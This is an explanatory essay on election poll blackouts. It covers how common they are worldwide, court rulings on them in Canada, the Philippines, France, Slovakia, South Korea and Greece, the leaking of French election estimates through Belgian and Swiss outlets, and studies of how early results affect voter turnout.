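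It is hard to tell whether blackouts are becoming more common, because the surveys covered different countries each time. Frankovic and Jodice report blackouts in 20% of 45 countries in 1984, 55% of 133 in 2017, and 45% of 157 in the latest survey, which added many places that have no election polls to ban. Among countries in both of the last two surveys, little changed outside Latin America.

*Freedom to Conduct Opinion Polls* (Frankovic, Johnson and Stavrakantonaki, 2018) reports that by 2017, Argentina, Greece, Portugal, Romania and South Korea had eased their poll blackout rules, while Brazil, Chile, Egypt, El Salvador and Singapore had tightened theirs. Honduras went from no ban in 2002 to a 30-day ban.

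Many countries also restrict exit polls, which are surveys of people who have just voted. In the 2017 survey, 11% of countries didn't allow them, and 19% kept interviewers out of polling stations. In ten countries, the news media could never report exit poll results.

These surveys are imperfect evidence because WAPOR and ESOMAR represent pollsters and openly campaign against blackouts, and because the surveys rely on reports from local experts. In 2017, the experts in 5% of countries knew that there was a ban but not how long it lasted. The surveys' overall findings are probably still right, since a country's pollsters have good reason to know when they may publish.

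The penalties can be serious. In 16 of the 157 countries, the experts reported that people had been arrested for reporting polls.

### The reasons for a ban, and the alternative

Many of these laws date from the 1980s, when polls became a regular part of campaigns in established democracies. WAPOR's president, Claire Durand, recalls in the foreword to the 2017 survey that politicians worried about a bandwagon effect among uninformed voters and about fake polls published to sway the vote. Governments have since also argued that nobody has time to check or answer a misleading poll published just before the vote, and that voters deserve a few quiet days to think about the issues instead of who is ahead.

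A government's choice among these reasons matters because some concern inaccurate polls and others concern accurate ones. The legal scholars Graeme Orr and Ron Levy distinguish embargoes like these from rules that make pollsters disclose their methods. A disclosure rule might require a newspaper to print who paid for the poll, how many people answered and when. This helps readers spot a bad poll, but it doesn't reduce the bandwagon effect of a good one and might even strengthen it by making the poll more believable. So if a government defends its ban as protection against misleading polls, a court can ask why disclosure wouldn't be enough. If the government is worried about the bandwagon effect, disclosure isn't really an alternative, but the government has to defend keeping accurate information from voters.

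Pollsters object to blackouts first because they make access to polls unequal. Frankovic and colleagues point out that anyone who can pay for the results can still get them during a blackout, and Durand adds that rumors about polls replace the polls themselves. Long bans also make it harder to improve polling. If the last published poll is a month old and differs from the election result, researchers can't tell whether the pollster made a mistake or voters changed their minds.

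Polls also become more accurate as election day approaches, which weakens the argument for banning them because they can be wrong. A blackout withholds the most accurate polls and leaves voters with the older, less reliable ones they have already read.

Frankovic and colleagues also blame a blackout for some of the trouble after the 2017 election in Honduras, when both sides alleged fraud and protests turned violent. With no polls for the last 30 days before the vote, the public had no warning of how close the result would be. The blackout may have contributed, but a poll may not calm people who believe that officials have rigged the count.

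### Canada's three-day ban

Canada's elections law used to prohibit publishing the results of any new voter poll during the last three days of a federal campaign. The publishers of the Globe and Mail and several other newspapers challenged the ban. Two Ontario courts agreed that it limited free expression but found the limit reasonable. The Supreme Court of Canada then ruled for the newspapers, 5 to 3, in *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998).

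Once someone shows that a law limits a right in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the government has to justify the limit. The court uses a proportionality test, which it laid down in an earlier case, *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The government must show that

1. the law has a pressing and substantial aim,
2. the limit is rationally connected to that aim,
3. the limit impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and
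4. the good it does outweighs the harm.

The law in *Thomson* was meant to guard against inaccurate or misleading polls that appear too late for anyone to respond. Justice Michel Bastarache, writing for the majority, accepted this aim and agreed that the law was rationally connected to it. A law that stops all late polls will also stop the misleading ones.

The ban failed at the third step. Bastarache found that the harm was neither widespread nor significant, because misleading late polls did not affect a large number of voters. The court had sometimes accepted weaker evidence when a law protected a vulnerable group, but he did not think Canadian voters were one. The government also did not explain why it had passed over much less intrusive measures. The obvious one was to make pollsters publish their methods, so that rival pollsters and journalists could point out a bad poll's flaws.

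The ban also failed at the fourth step. Its benefits were doubtful, and it did considerable harm by keeping every voter from reading accurate polls in the days when many were making up their minds. Bastarache called the idea that the state should shield voters from information because it might influence them "gravely insulting", as Canada Watch's *Horse race of another kind* (1999) notes.

Justice Charles Gonthier dissented, joined by Chief Justice Antonio Lamer and Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé. They agreed that the ban limited free expression but considered the limit reasonable. The main argument for that view is that a bad poll can do real damage, because readers tend to treat polls as scientific, and checking one takes a few days. Making the pollster disclose the sample size helps little if the poll comes out on Saturday and people vote on Monday. The ban also lasted only three days,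 and voters could still read everything published before it. Gonthier was also more willing than the majority to defer to Parliament where social science can't give a clear answer.

The dissenters had some support in the court's earlier decisions. The year before, in *Libman v. Quebec*, the court had accepted that a legislature may limit spending in a referendum campaign to keep the rich from crowding out other voices, although it struck down the limits in that case as too strict. The majority distinguished *Libman* from this case, which is fairly plausible, since a spending limit stops one side from dominating the debate, whereas a published poll is available to both.

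The majority seems right on the evidence. The dissenters' argument about time is good, but weaker than it appears. The ban might prevent some late errors, but if a misleading poll came out four days before the vote, just before the deadline, other pollsters couldn't then publish new results to correct it.

The newspapers had also argued that the ban violated the right to vote, because a vote should be informed. The Ontario Court of Appeal had answered that this right doesn't entitle voters to all relevant information on every day of a campaign. The Supreme Court's majority found no need to decide the question, but it indicated that a restriction on information would violate the right to vote only if it undermined effective representation. The dissenters found no violation. The newspapers therefore won more on their own right to speak than on the public's right to know.

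Parliament replaced the ban in 2000 with disclosure rules and a blackout on new polls that covers only election day itself.

### The Philippine bans of 15 and 7 days

The Philippine Fair Election Act, signed in February 2001, made it a crime to publish surveys about national candidates in the 15 days before an election, or about local candidates in the last 7. Social Weather Stations, a nonprofit polling institute, and the publisher of the Manila Standard challenged the ban because they wanted to publish surveys until the election on May 14. The Supreme Court ruled for them, 7 to 5, on May 5, when the national ban was already in force.

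The election commission, COMELEC, defended the law as proportionate. It argued that the ban was rationally connected to preventing manipulated surveys and the bandwagon effect, was narrow, and did little damage because it lasted only a couple of weeks. The pollsters replied that they had published surveys as late as two days before the 1992, 1995 and 1998 elections without confusing anyone.

In *Social Weather Stations, Incorporated vs. Commission on Elections* (2001), Justice Vicente Mendoza's main opinion for the Supreme Court of the Philippines began by classifying the law as a prior restraint. Courts in the American tradition, which the Philippines largely follows, presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the Commission had to overcome a presumption that Canada's government didn't face.

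He then applied a test from an American case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). Under this test, a law that limits speech must be within the government's power and further an important interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the limit must be no greater than necessary. The ban failed the last two conditions.

The law failed the first of these requirements because the supposed danger came from the content of the surveys. During the ban, columnists and radio hosts could still say that a candidate was winning, but those who had surveyed voters could not. Mendoza concluded that the law favored personal opinion over statistics. In a separate opinion, Justice Jose Melo complained more rudely that it left the field open to "any two-bit scribbler masquerading as a legitimate journalist".

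The ban was also greater than necessary, because COMELEC could already stop false or misleading election propaganda, including bogus surveys, after notice and a hearing, and leave honest surveys alone. Mendoza also doubted that the government could legitimately suppress speech to counter the bandwagon effect. He considered it voters' own business if they liked to back a winner.

The most important part of the opinion for any kind of embargo is the reply to COMELEC's point about time. Mendoza held that a ban is no less total because it is temporary. For those 15 days, the law suppressed a whole category of speech, and it did so directly. Justice Reynato Puno added that only something on the level of national security could justify a prior restraint, and that this one was too broad in any case. It covered surveys about candidates' platforms and qualifications as well as their popularity, and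 made no distinction between careful and sloppy work. (Mendoza gave the traditional examples of information that a government may suppress in advance, such as the sailing dates of troopships.)

Justice Santiago Kapunan's dissent is stronger than the main opinion's summary of it suggests. He would have weighed the public interest against the pollsters' rights without a heavy presumption on either side. He argued that surveys influence voters differently from propaganda. A campaign advertisement gives voters reasons to choose a candidate, but a survey leads them to believe that the election is already decided and that a vote for anyone but the leader is wasted. Trailing candidates then lose votes because people expect them to lose.

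Kapunan also answered the argument about lighter measures. The same law already made pollsters disclose information about their surveys and let interested parties inspect the data. He thought these rules worked well earlier in the campaign but were useless for a survey published the day before the vote, when nobody had time to examine it. That is also when people with money have the strongest motive to buy a favorable result. Mendoza's alternative requires notice and a hearing, and there would be no time for those either.

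Senators also wanted the law to prevent two local practices. One was junking, in which parties abandon their own weak candidates after a bad survey. The other was *dagdag-bawas* ("add and subtract"), a fraud in which officials take votes from one candidate and credit them to another. A senator who appeared in the surveys to hold one of the last winning places would be a natural target. The fear of fraud is understandable, but it is a strange reason to silence pollsters, because independent surveys are one of the few ways to detect tampering with a count. The same court had made this point about exit polls a year earlier.

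In that earlier case, *ABS-CBN v. COMELEC* (2000), the Philippine Supreme Court struck down the election commission's ban on exit polls and described such polls as a possible tool against election fraud. Justice Artemio Panganiban relied on that ruling in 2001. He also cited *Daily Herald Co. v. Munro* (1988), in which an American appeals court struck down a Washington state law against exit polling near polling places. The American court held that a state's general interest in insulating voters from outside influences can't justify limiting speech.

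Both sides also pointed to other countries. The government's lawyer counted 78 with restrictions on polls and Kapunan counted 28, with blackouts ranging from one day in New Zealand to 42 days in South Africa. The pollsters listed countries without restrictions, including Britain, Sweden and Ukraine. Mendoza fairly called the comparison inconclusive, since the number of countries with such laws doesn't show whether the laws work.

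### Rulings in Europe

Two French high courts disagreed about whether a ban on publishing polls was compatible with the freedom of expression article of the European Convention on Human Rights. A 1977 law prohibited publishing polls during the week before each round of voting. In 1999, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the law was compatible with the article. It accepted that legislators could want a pause in the polls so that possibly mistaken forecasts of the candidates' chances wouldn't sway people at the last moment. In 2001, the Cour de cassation, the highest court for criminal cases, held that the law was incompatible because the ban was not necessary to protect any of the interests for which the Convention allows limits on expression.

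One supreme court had upheld the ban, but the other would not allow anyone to be punished for breaking it. Parliament resolved the conflict in February 2002 by shortening the blackout to election day and the day before. By then, French voters could read the banned polls on foreign websites.

The debate continues in France, where Socialists and their allies wanted in July 2026 to prohibit polls in certain circumstances as legislative or presidential elections approach. Feldman (2026), in *Faut-il interdire les sondages sur les intentions de vote ?*, attacks the idea as an old reflex of the left.

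Constitutional courts in Hungary (2007) and Slovenia (2011) struck down bans of about a week. The most extreme case was in Slovakia, which already had a two-week blackout when its parliament voted in late 2019 to extend it to 50 days, a few months before a general election. President Zuzana Čaputová challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which suspended it before the election and struck it down in 2020. A ban of that length would have covered nearly the entire campaign. The politicians who voted for it were about to face the voters, so they had a conflict of interest in deciding how long to suppress information about their own popularity.

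### The rulings for restriction

Nine years after *Thomson*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ban on sending election results to any district where the polls were still open (*R. v. Bryan*, 2007). Canada has several time zones, so officials in the Atlantic provinces used to start counting while people farther west were still voting. During the 2000 election, Paul Bryan posted the results from 32 Atlantic districts, about 11% of the country's districts, on a website. A court convicted him, an appeal judge overturned the conviction and a higher court restored it. The Supreme Court ruled against him by 5 votes to 4.

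Bastarache, who had written the ruling against the poll ban, also wrote the leading opinion in favor of this one. He said the law's aim was "informational equality", meaning that no group of voters should have general access to information that others lack. Without the law, a voter in Vancouver could learn the Atlantic results and vote strategically, a chance that a voter in Halifax never had. The ban lasted two or three hours on one day and affected only people who voted late.

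The court also set a much lower standard of evidence. Bastarache reasoned that nobody can measure a loss of public confidence in elections precisely, so logic and reason, supported by some social science, could be enough. The government relied on a royal commission's report and a 2005 poll in which 70% of Canadians said that informational equality was important. Because one purpose of the law was to prevent people from feeling that elections were unfair, evidence of that feeling counted as evidence of harm.

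Bastarache also considered staggered voting hours as an alternative. Canada already used them, and they reduced the gap between the first count and the last vote, but some gap remained. He accepted Parliament's view that only a ban would close it. Justice Morris Fish, who agreed with the result, stressed that the law briefly delayed the results without suppressing any information. Everyone could read them that night.

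The four dissenters included Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, who had been with the majority in *Thomson*, and Justice Ian Binnie, who had argued that case for the newspapers before he became a judge. They thought the government had not proved enough harm to justify the ban, especially since staggered hours had reduced the problem. According to a summary by CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, they also insisted that Canadians are entitled to learn who represents them as soon as possible, and that telecommunications technology had made the ban obsolete. TheCourt.ca's *R v Bryan* reports that Justice Rosalie Abella quoted an expert who called the blackout "more a fiction" for anyone truly interested in the count.

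The majority answered that private emails and phone calls don't matter much as long as the law prevents widespread distribution. That position is reasonable for a three-hour ban, though it becomes weaker every year. Parliament repealed the ban in 2014.

The court's treatment of evidence is harder to defend. The lawyers Bredt and Finley criticize the low standard of proof in *Bryan*, and they have a point. If a poll about people's sense of fairness can help justify a restriction on speech, the government could have justified its three-day ban by commissioning a poll showing that voters disliked late polls. Perhaps the better defense of the result is that the inequality needed no proof. Everyone could see that western voters would have information that Atlantic voters had lacked, whereas the claim that late polls mislead many people was a prediction that might be false.

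The strongest ruling in favor of an actual poll blackout came from the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. South Korea used to ban publishing polls throughout the official campaign, which lasted 23 days in a presidential election. A court fined Kim Jong-Cheol, a journalist, for publishing previously unreported polls about a week before the December 1997 election.

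In *Kim Jong-Cheol v. Republic of Korea* (2005), the committee found no violation of his freedom of expression. It accepted that a country may give voters a limited period of reflection, free from considerations unrelated to the issues. It also took into account the similar rules in many other countries and the particular recent history of South Korea's democracy. It did not consider the fine excessive.

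This ruling gives only limited support to long bans. The committee called 23 days unusually long but didn't decide whether it was acceptable, because Kim had published in the last week before the election, when a much shorter ban would also have applied. It didn't ask for evidence that polls harm voters, and it gave little attention to disclosure rules or other alternatives. International bodies also tend to defer more to a country's election law than that country's own supreme court does. South Korea shortened the ban to the last six days that same year.

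The European Court of Human Rights has said even less. In *Dimitras and Others v. Greece* (2017), a group of Greek voters challenged a law that barred the media from publishing polls for 15 days before the 2009 elections. The court dismissed their complaint as inadmissible, without a full judgment on whether a newspaper or pollster would have to accept a ban of that length. The applicants wanted to read polls, and nobody had stopped them from publishing anything. Governments can't fairly cite the case as approval of a two-week blackout.

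### Why some bans survived

If one arranges these laws by length, the rulings don't follow any clear order.

| What the law prohibited | For how long | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early election results (Canada) | 2 to 3 hours | Upheld, 5 to 4 |
| New polls (Canada) | 3 days | Struck down, 5 to 3 |
| Polls (France) | 1 week | Upheld by one high court, rejected by another |
| Polls (Philippines) | 15 days, or 7 for local candidates | Struck down, 7 to 5 |
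| Polls (Greece) | 15 days | Voters' complaint inadmissible |
| Polls (South Korea) | 23 days | Conviction upheld for publishing in the last week |
| Polls (Slovakia) | 50 days | Struck down |

The length of the ban clearly helped the Canadian government in *Bryan* and hurt the Slovak government, but length doesn't explain every ruling. A journalist lost over a publication seven days before an election, while newspapers won against a three-day ban. What voters lose also depends on when the ban ends. An election result is as useful at ten in the evening as at seven, but a poll from the last three days of a campaign is worthless to a voter who can read it only after the election. For that voter, a short delay has the same effect as never publishing the poll.

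Differences in the standard of proof explain more of the pattern. The Canadian majority in 1998 wanted evidence that misleading polls affected many voters, and the Philippine majority began with a presumption against the law. Governments could not meet either standard, but they won where judges accepted arguments from reason and common sense or deferred to the legislature. A government with a good argument for banning publication can therefore still lose if it has never studied the harm.

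Less restrictive alternatives mattered most when the government was worried about misleading information. A ban on all polls is hard to defend as a remedy for misleading ones when the government could require pollsters to disclose their methods. Kapunan's reply, that disclosure comes too late to help in the last few days, is the best available, but it justifies a ban only for those days. The Canadian government had an easier case to make in *Bryan*, because the Atlantic results were accurate and disclosure could not have given all voters the same information.

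The most useful distinction between the ban in *Bryan* and a poll blackout is probably their effect on equality among voters. The ban put western voters in the same position as Atlantic voters, who had voted without knowing any results. A poll blackout usually makes voters less equal, because only those who can afford private polls have the latest figures. Mendoza treated this as harmless because candidates can commission their own surveys, but a voter can't.

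## Do poll blackouts hold when foreign outlets publish?

A poll blackout won't stop people who are determined to find the numbers once a newspaper or broadcaster across the border publishes them. French officials have faced this problem since 1997, and threatening foreign publishers has done little to solve it. They have had more success with pollsters, who are few, work under French law and can choose not to produce a figure. Even when foreign outlets publish, a ban probably still keeps many people from seeing the numbers before they vote, but the evidence for this is indirect.

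### France since 1997

At its 1997 parliamentary election, France still banned new polls for a week before each round of voting. The Swiss newspaper Tribune de Genève commissioned its own poll and published it anyway. According to Marlowe's *Banned Internet poll savoured by voters*, a report in the Irish Times, the French had paid little attention to the daily polls for a month but were suddenly desperate to read this one. France Soir risked a fine of up to 500,000 francs if it printed the results, so it put the Tribune's web address in its front-page headline instead. By the day before the vote, the website couldn't keep up with demand. The Tribune had sold out in Paris, and so had a French newspaper from the Pyrenees that had defied the ban.

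Parliament shortened the ban to two days in 2002, which removed most of the reason to look abroad for ordinary polls. The dispute then shifted to estimates made on election day. Polling stations in villages and small towns closed at 6 pm, but those in the big cities stayed open until 8. Pollsters used the counts from some of the stations that closed early to estimate the national result. These estimates were ready before 7 pm and had historically been accurate to within one percentage point, according to an AFP report, *Twitter, Facebook to steamroll French vote result rules* (2012). French broadcasters received them under an embargo until 8, so for about an hour they had a very good idea who had won while people in Paris were still voting.

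In the 2007 French presidential election, Belgian and Swiss outlets published early estimates online, and some of their sites were overloaded by traffic from France. *French seeking election news sent overseas*, a trade-press article, also reports traffic to news sites inside France, which couldn't legally publish estimates. Visits began to climb at 2 pm, peaked between 6 and 8, and fell as soon as the television networks announced the result. Some sites had three times their usual number of visitors, many of whom were presumably looking for early estimates.

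By 2012, most French adults expected the embargo to be broken. Harris Interactive's *La diffusion de sondages ou d'estimations sur les réseaux sociaux* (2012) reports a survey of 1,834 French adults, conducted a week before the first round of the presidential election. Even after being reminded that it was illegal, 86% expected polls or estimates to appear on social media before 8 pm.

Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, RTBF, ignored France's embargo on exit polls and had a record day, with ten times its normal traffic, according to Slattery's *Ban on French election exit polls ignored*. The Brussels newspaper Le Soir told its readers that publication was illegal in France and that it had the first results anyway. Twitter users referred to the candidates by code names, hoping to avoid a fine. French bloggers had suggested "Hungary" for Nicolas Sarkozy, who is of Hungarian descent,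 and "Holland" for François Hollande.

### Why the numbers get out

French law bans publishing these figures but not producing them, so newsrooms and party offices have them by early evening. A Belgian broadcaster that publishes them gets a huge audience for one night and is subject to Belgian law. Its French readers speak the same language and only have to type in an address. Getting the figures from abroad was already fairly easy in 1997, although the website struggled and the paper copies ran out. By 2012, anyone with the figures and a Twitter account could pass them on in seconds.

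A government that wants to stop foreign outlets from undermining a poll blackout can target the publishers, the readers or the supply of polls. Sarkozy, then both president and a candidate, dismissed targeting readers. He asked whether the state should put up a digital barrier or scramble people's computers, and said he wouldn't be shocked if citizens looked at foreign websites.

### Threatening the publishers

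Before the 2012 vote, France's polling commission, the official body that checks published polls, said it would sue any French or foreign outlet that broke the embargo. The maximum fines were €75,000 for a person and €375,000 for a company, according to *French pollsters agree to forego early exit polls*, a Reuters story carried by International Business Times. The commission's president, Marie-Ève Aubin, warned that linking to a foreign story would also count as publication, and that some code names were too obvious to be an excuse.

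Neither the commission nor the separate body that supervised the campaign could impose these fines itself. The supervisory body could only refer offenders to a prosecutor or another authority, or speak out publicly, according to its report, Commission nationale de contrôle (2012). The two bodies issued joint warnings to the press. Officials also announced that 20 people were searching the web for offenders, according to the law blogger Cuniberti (2012), in *Yes We Can, Except in Belgium*.

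By the next morning, French prosecutors were investigating several Belgian outlets and journalists. RTBF replied that it operated under Belgian law. Le Soir was modifying its site to handle more visitors in the second round. French officials also reported AFP, France's main news agency, to the prosecutor.

The investigation didn't end the practice. In the 2017 presidential election, the polling commission again found breaches, particularly on Swiss and Belgian sites, and again reported them to the Paris prosecutor. *La commission des sondages face aux élections présidentielle et législatives de 2017*, the commission's account of that year by Aubin and Guyomar, mentions no penalties. Even a large fine won't deter a foreign outlet that doesn't expect to pay it and can draw ten times its usual audience by publishing.

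Prosecutors have sometimes failed to convict French editors too. In 1995, a Paris appeals court upheld the acquittal of the publishing directors of four newspapers, including Libération and Le Parisien. France's general press law presumes that the director is responsible for what a newspaper prints, but the polling law didn't refer to it. The prosecutor therefore had to prove that each director had personally taken part in publishing the poll, and couldn't. France's polling commission, the Commission des sondages, described this problem after the 1997 election in a paper on reforming the law, *La réforme de la législation relative aux sondages d'opinion en matière électorale*.

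The threats had some effect on people within reach of French courts. In 2007, French bloggers complained that foreign media had an unfair advantage, but didn't republish the estimates because they feared fines. In 2012, the French broadcasters, newspapers and magazines that AFP contacted said they would respect the embargo, and officials believed their warnings had persuaded some outlets to drop plans to break it.

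But this restraint was fragile. Many of the outlets told AFP they might reconsider if another French outlet published first. Libération's editor reserved the right to publish if the gap between the leading candidates was big and the sources were reliable. One French outlet publishing early could therefore have damaged the embargo more than all the Belgian outlets together.

### Cutting off the supply

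Nearly all published French election polls come from nine firms, so the polling commission could negotiate with all of them together. In 2012, the firms promised not to run exit polls on election day or give their estimates to foreign media that wouldn't respect the embargo.

The second promise changed at least one newspaper's behavior. Le Temps, in Geneva, told readers that in earlier elections French pollsters' estimates had reached foreign media easily, with their sources attached. Now it could get them only secondhand and would have to disregard the pollsters' promises to publish them, so it decided to wait until 8:01 pm. Le Soir faced the same French threats and pollsters' promise but published anyway.

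Two newspapers are weak evidence, and Le Temps may have had other reasons for its decision. But it cited the supply of figures and didn't mention French prosecutors. The promise seems to have made publication less attractive but still possible, because the pollsters kept sending estimates to paying customers, mainly television and radio stations, and political parties also got early access. Any of them could have passed the figures to someone in Brussels.

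The promise not to conduct exit polls held up better. According to *Quelle adaptation des règles applicables à l'élection du Président de la République* (2012), a report on the election by the French legal think tank Le Club des juristes, all nine firms kept it, so they had no exit poll results to leak.

But exit polls were the wrong thing to remove if the main aim was to keep late voters from learning the outcome. The think tank considers them unreliable. It considers partial results from the places that close first equally unreliable, because they are a poor guide to the national result. It considers estimates from sample polling stations very reliable, and the pollsters kept producing those.

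The promise was more useful against false information. On the day of the first round, Cuniberti wrote that polls had been available since mid-afternoon, well before the first polling stations on the mainland closed. If the nine firms kept their word, those figures came from someone else or were invented. In 2017, when the firms made the same promise, the commission could tell voters that any supposed exit poll was a rumor or an attempt at manipulation.

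France loses little by giving up exit polls, because officials count the ballots quickly and the estimates based on them are good. A country where people distrust the count would lose more. Exit polls can help expose fraud, as the Philippine Supreme Court recognized, so an agreement by pollsters not to conduct them could remove an important check.

The Club des juristes also proposed keeping polling stations that closed at 6 pm open until 7, which didn't depend on anybody keeping a secret. Pollsters need about 20 minutes to produce an estimate from sample stations, and the think tank calculated that readers of foreign websites would see almost nothing before 7:45 under this schedule. It rejected keeping every station open until 8 because volunteers count the ballots and many small towns would struggle to find enough of them so late.

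France had made this change by the 2017 presidential election, when the polling commission announced that no reliable estimate could exist before 7:45 p.m. That left a late voter perhaps fifteen minutes to find a leaked estimate, reconsider and get to a polling station. In 2012, good estimates had been available online for nearly an hour before voting ended. The change was probably the most effective thing France did about the problem, and it placed no new limit on what anyone could publish.

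The embargo still depends on trust in the last few minutes before it lifts. Elabe's *Elections législatives 1er tour* (2024), the pollster's first-round estimate for the 2024 parliamentary elections, was marked 7:50 pm and carried a notice that the embargo would lift at 8. It gave the National Rally and its allies 33% of the vote and projected 260 to 310 seats for them. A week later, Elabe's *Elections législatives 2nd tour* (2024), marked 7:53, gave them 113 to 148 seats. The seat figures differ so much because the first was a projection about a round of voting that hadn't happened yet. A reader who got the first-round estimate early would have had a good estimate of the vote but a very poor guide to the next parliament.

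### Who sees private polls

Aubin defended the embargo in 2012 by arguing that all voters have a right to the same information. The principle is fair, but voters have never all had equal information under the law.

The polling commission has long counted results as published if anyone who wants them can get them, for example by subscribing to a newsletter or visiting a website. The ban doesn't apply to results shared with a restricted group of readers with a fixed limit. A party can therefore commission a poll during the blackout and show it to its strategists, and an investor could do the same under the commission's definition. If the poll leaks, the client who paid for it isn't liable unless they helped publish it.

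The French state also had private polls, conducted by its own police, while it was enforcing the ban on publishing polls. The commission mentions in its paper on reforming the law that the press had fairly often obtained polls conducted by the Renseignements généraux, a police intelligence service.

Foreign publication lets some ordinary voters see what insiders see, but it creates a new inequality between those voters and the rest. After the 1997 election, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale complained in a parliamentary question that foreign newspapers and the internet had given the French unequal access to information. In a passage quoted by Dalloz Actu Étudiant, a French court answered this kind of complaint by reasoning that the law applied to everyone and that borderless technology didn't make it discriminatory. The law's text does treat everyone alike, but in 1997 a voter who had no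 internet connection and couldn't find a copy of the Tribune de Genève still had less information than voters who did.

The people who benefited in 2012 were probably those who already followed politics online. Harris Interactive found that 39% of French adults would certainly or probably look at early figures on social media if they appeared, compared with 65% of active Twitter users. Even among those who thought early publication would be a bad thing, a quarter planned to look.

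### How much a leaky ban still does

The same survey offers some support for keeping the ban. Although 39% of people would look, a majority wouldn't, and 33% were certain that they wouldn't. At 8 pm the result is on every television channel and is very hard to miss, so a leaky embargo probably exposes far fewer people to the numbers than open publication would. The embargo also only needs to work on people who haven't voted yet, which excludes everyone in the towns where voting has already ended.

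These are stated intentions from an online panel, though, and people may not have known what they would do. The traffic figures are also inconclusive, because ten times RTBF's normal audience could still be a small share of French voters, and some of those visitors had surely voted already. The survey is even weaker evidence about whether early figures influence votes. Only 12% of registered voters thought the figures could affect their own vote, while 56% of respondents thought they could affect other people's. Unless easily influenced people were unusually honest about it, respondents either underestimated the effect on themselves or overestimated the effect on others.

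The ban can also make people more interested in the forbidden numbers, as it did in 1997, and it makes a fake poll harder to rebut. On the Saturday before the first round in 2017, figures began to circulate that supposedly came from a poll an unnamed French firm had conducted after a terrorist attack two days earlier. No pollster could legally publish a real poll in reply. Instead, the polling commission contacted eight of the main firms, got a denial from each, and told voters on Sunday that the poll was an unfounded rumor.

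That worked because there were so few firms to call. But the commission also told voters to treat any figures they saw before 8 pm as meaningless, even though it had just acknowledged that reliable ones could exist from 7:45. A voter who followed this advice on seeing a genuine leak in those last fifteen minutes would have dismissed an estimate that was probably right.

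## What effects have polls and bans on them been measured to have?

Fewer people vote when they can find out beforehand who has won. Two studies of French elections measured a drop of about 11 percentage points in one case and about 1 point in another. The evidence on ordinary polls, published days or weeks before a vote, is mixed, and there is very little research on bans themselves.

Arguments about poll blackouts often conflate three questions: whether polls change how people vote, whether banning them does, and whether the change is bad. Polls can influence voters even if a ban achieves nothing because the results leak. A ban that works perfectly may still do harm if a voter would have learned from the poll that her favorite candidate had no chance and a similar one did.

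### Voting after the result was out

Until 2005, all of France voted on a Sunday, including overseas territories many hours behind Paris. Broadcasters announced the result when voting ended on the mainland, so people in the French Caribbean had it by about 2 pm and people in French Polynesia by about 9 am, while their own polling stations were still open. The announced figures were usually within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share, and the mainland has about 96% of the population, so there was rarely any doubt about the winner. France changed its constitution in 2003, at the suggestion of its Constitutional Council, to allow voting on other days. Since 2005, the western territories have voted on Saturday, before any results are announced.

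*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) used this reform to measure how knowing the result affects turnout. It compared the western territories with eastern ones, such as New Caledonia, which had always voted before the mainland result came out. This comparison helps separate the reform's effect from the 2007 presidential election's higher turnout across France.

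| Average turnout | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western territories (could know the result in 2002 but not in 2007) | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
| Eastern territories (could not know it in either year) | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

Turnout rose by 9 points where voters' information had not changed, so one would expect roughly the same rise in the west without the reform. Turnout in the west rose about 10 points more than that (11 in the paper's estimate, which isn't based on rounded averages). This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any lasting difference between the two groups, such as a longer trip to the polling station, but it assumes that turnout in both would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

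Morton and colleagues tried many variations of the analysis, including one with all 105 French departments and territories and every presidential election from 1981 to 2012. The estimates ranged from 6 to 18 points, with many close to 11. As a check, they also ran the analysis as if the reform had happened in 1994, and then as if it had applied to the eastern territories. They found no significant effect either time, as one would hope.

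One weakness is that the main comparison has only 36 observations from nine territories, five of them in the west. Another is that the 2002 election was unusual, because the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round. Leaving out the first round of that year gives similar but less precise estimates of 9 to 14 points.

A more serious problem is that the reform changed the day of the vote as well as what voters knew, and people in Martinique may just find Saturday more convenient. Morton and colleagues partly address this by looking at parliamentary elections, where the mainland result doesn't decide who will represent Martinique. Anything other than information that raised turnout in the west should have raised it in those elections too, and they found no significant rise. But in the simplest comparison with the eastern territories, the estimate was a rise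 of 4 points with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, which is too imprecise to rule out a rise of 11.

Still, the finding is believable, partly because we would expect some of these voters to stay home. They made up about 1.5% of the electorate and were deciding whether to vote in a contest that was already over. That also means we can infer little from the estimate about a poll published a week before an election, when nobody knows the result and votes can still affect it.

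### Did late voters follow the winner?

The same paper reports a bandwagon effect, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Morton and colleagues compared the leading candidate's margin in the western territories with that candidate's margin in the rest of France. Before the reform, each additional point of lead in the rest of France was associated with a western lead about 1.2 points larger. After the reform, it was associated with a western lead about 4 points smaller. They conclude that western voters had been siding with the winner when they knew who it was.

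The estimate after the reform depends on only four rounds of voting, two in 2007 and two in 2012. Nicolas Sarkozy, a conservative, led by about 5 and 6 points in 2007, and François Hollande, a Socialist, led by about 1.5 and 3 points in 2012. If people in the western territories liked Hollande better than Sarkozy, the leading candidate would have done worse there in 2007, when the leads were bigger, and the same pattern would appear without any bandwagon effect.

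If the effect is real, it could be because some voters switched to the winner, or because none did but the loser's supporters were more likely than the winner's to stay home. Morton and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which happened, though a legislator would presumably find switching much more troubling.

### The leak of 2017

Mainland voters can also learn the likely result early from foreign leaks, which France has failed to stop. While the French were still voting in the 2017 presidential runoff between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, Belgian media published what they said were surveys by four unnamed pollsters (Fortune, 2017).

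Grillo and Raiber (2024), in *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections*, estimate that the leak reduced turnout by 1.1 percentage points. They compared how turnout developed over the day in the first and second rounds, then compared that difference with the one in 2022, because late turnout might be low in any runoff or might have been low in 2017 for an unrelated reason. The drop was larger near the Belgian border, where people are presumably more likely to follow Belgian news. This makes it more likely that the leak was responsible.

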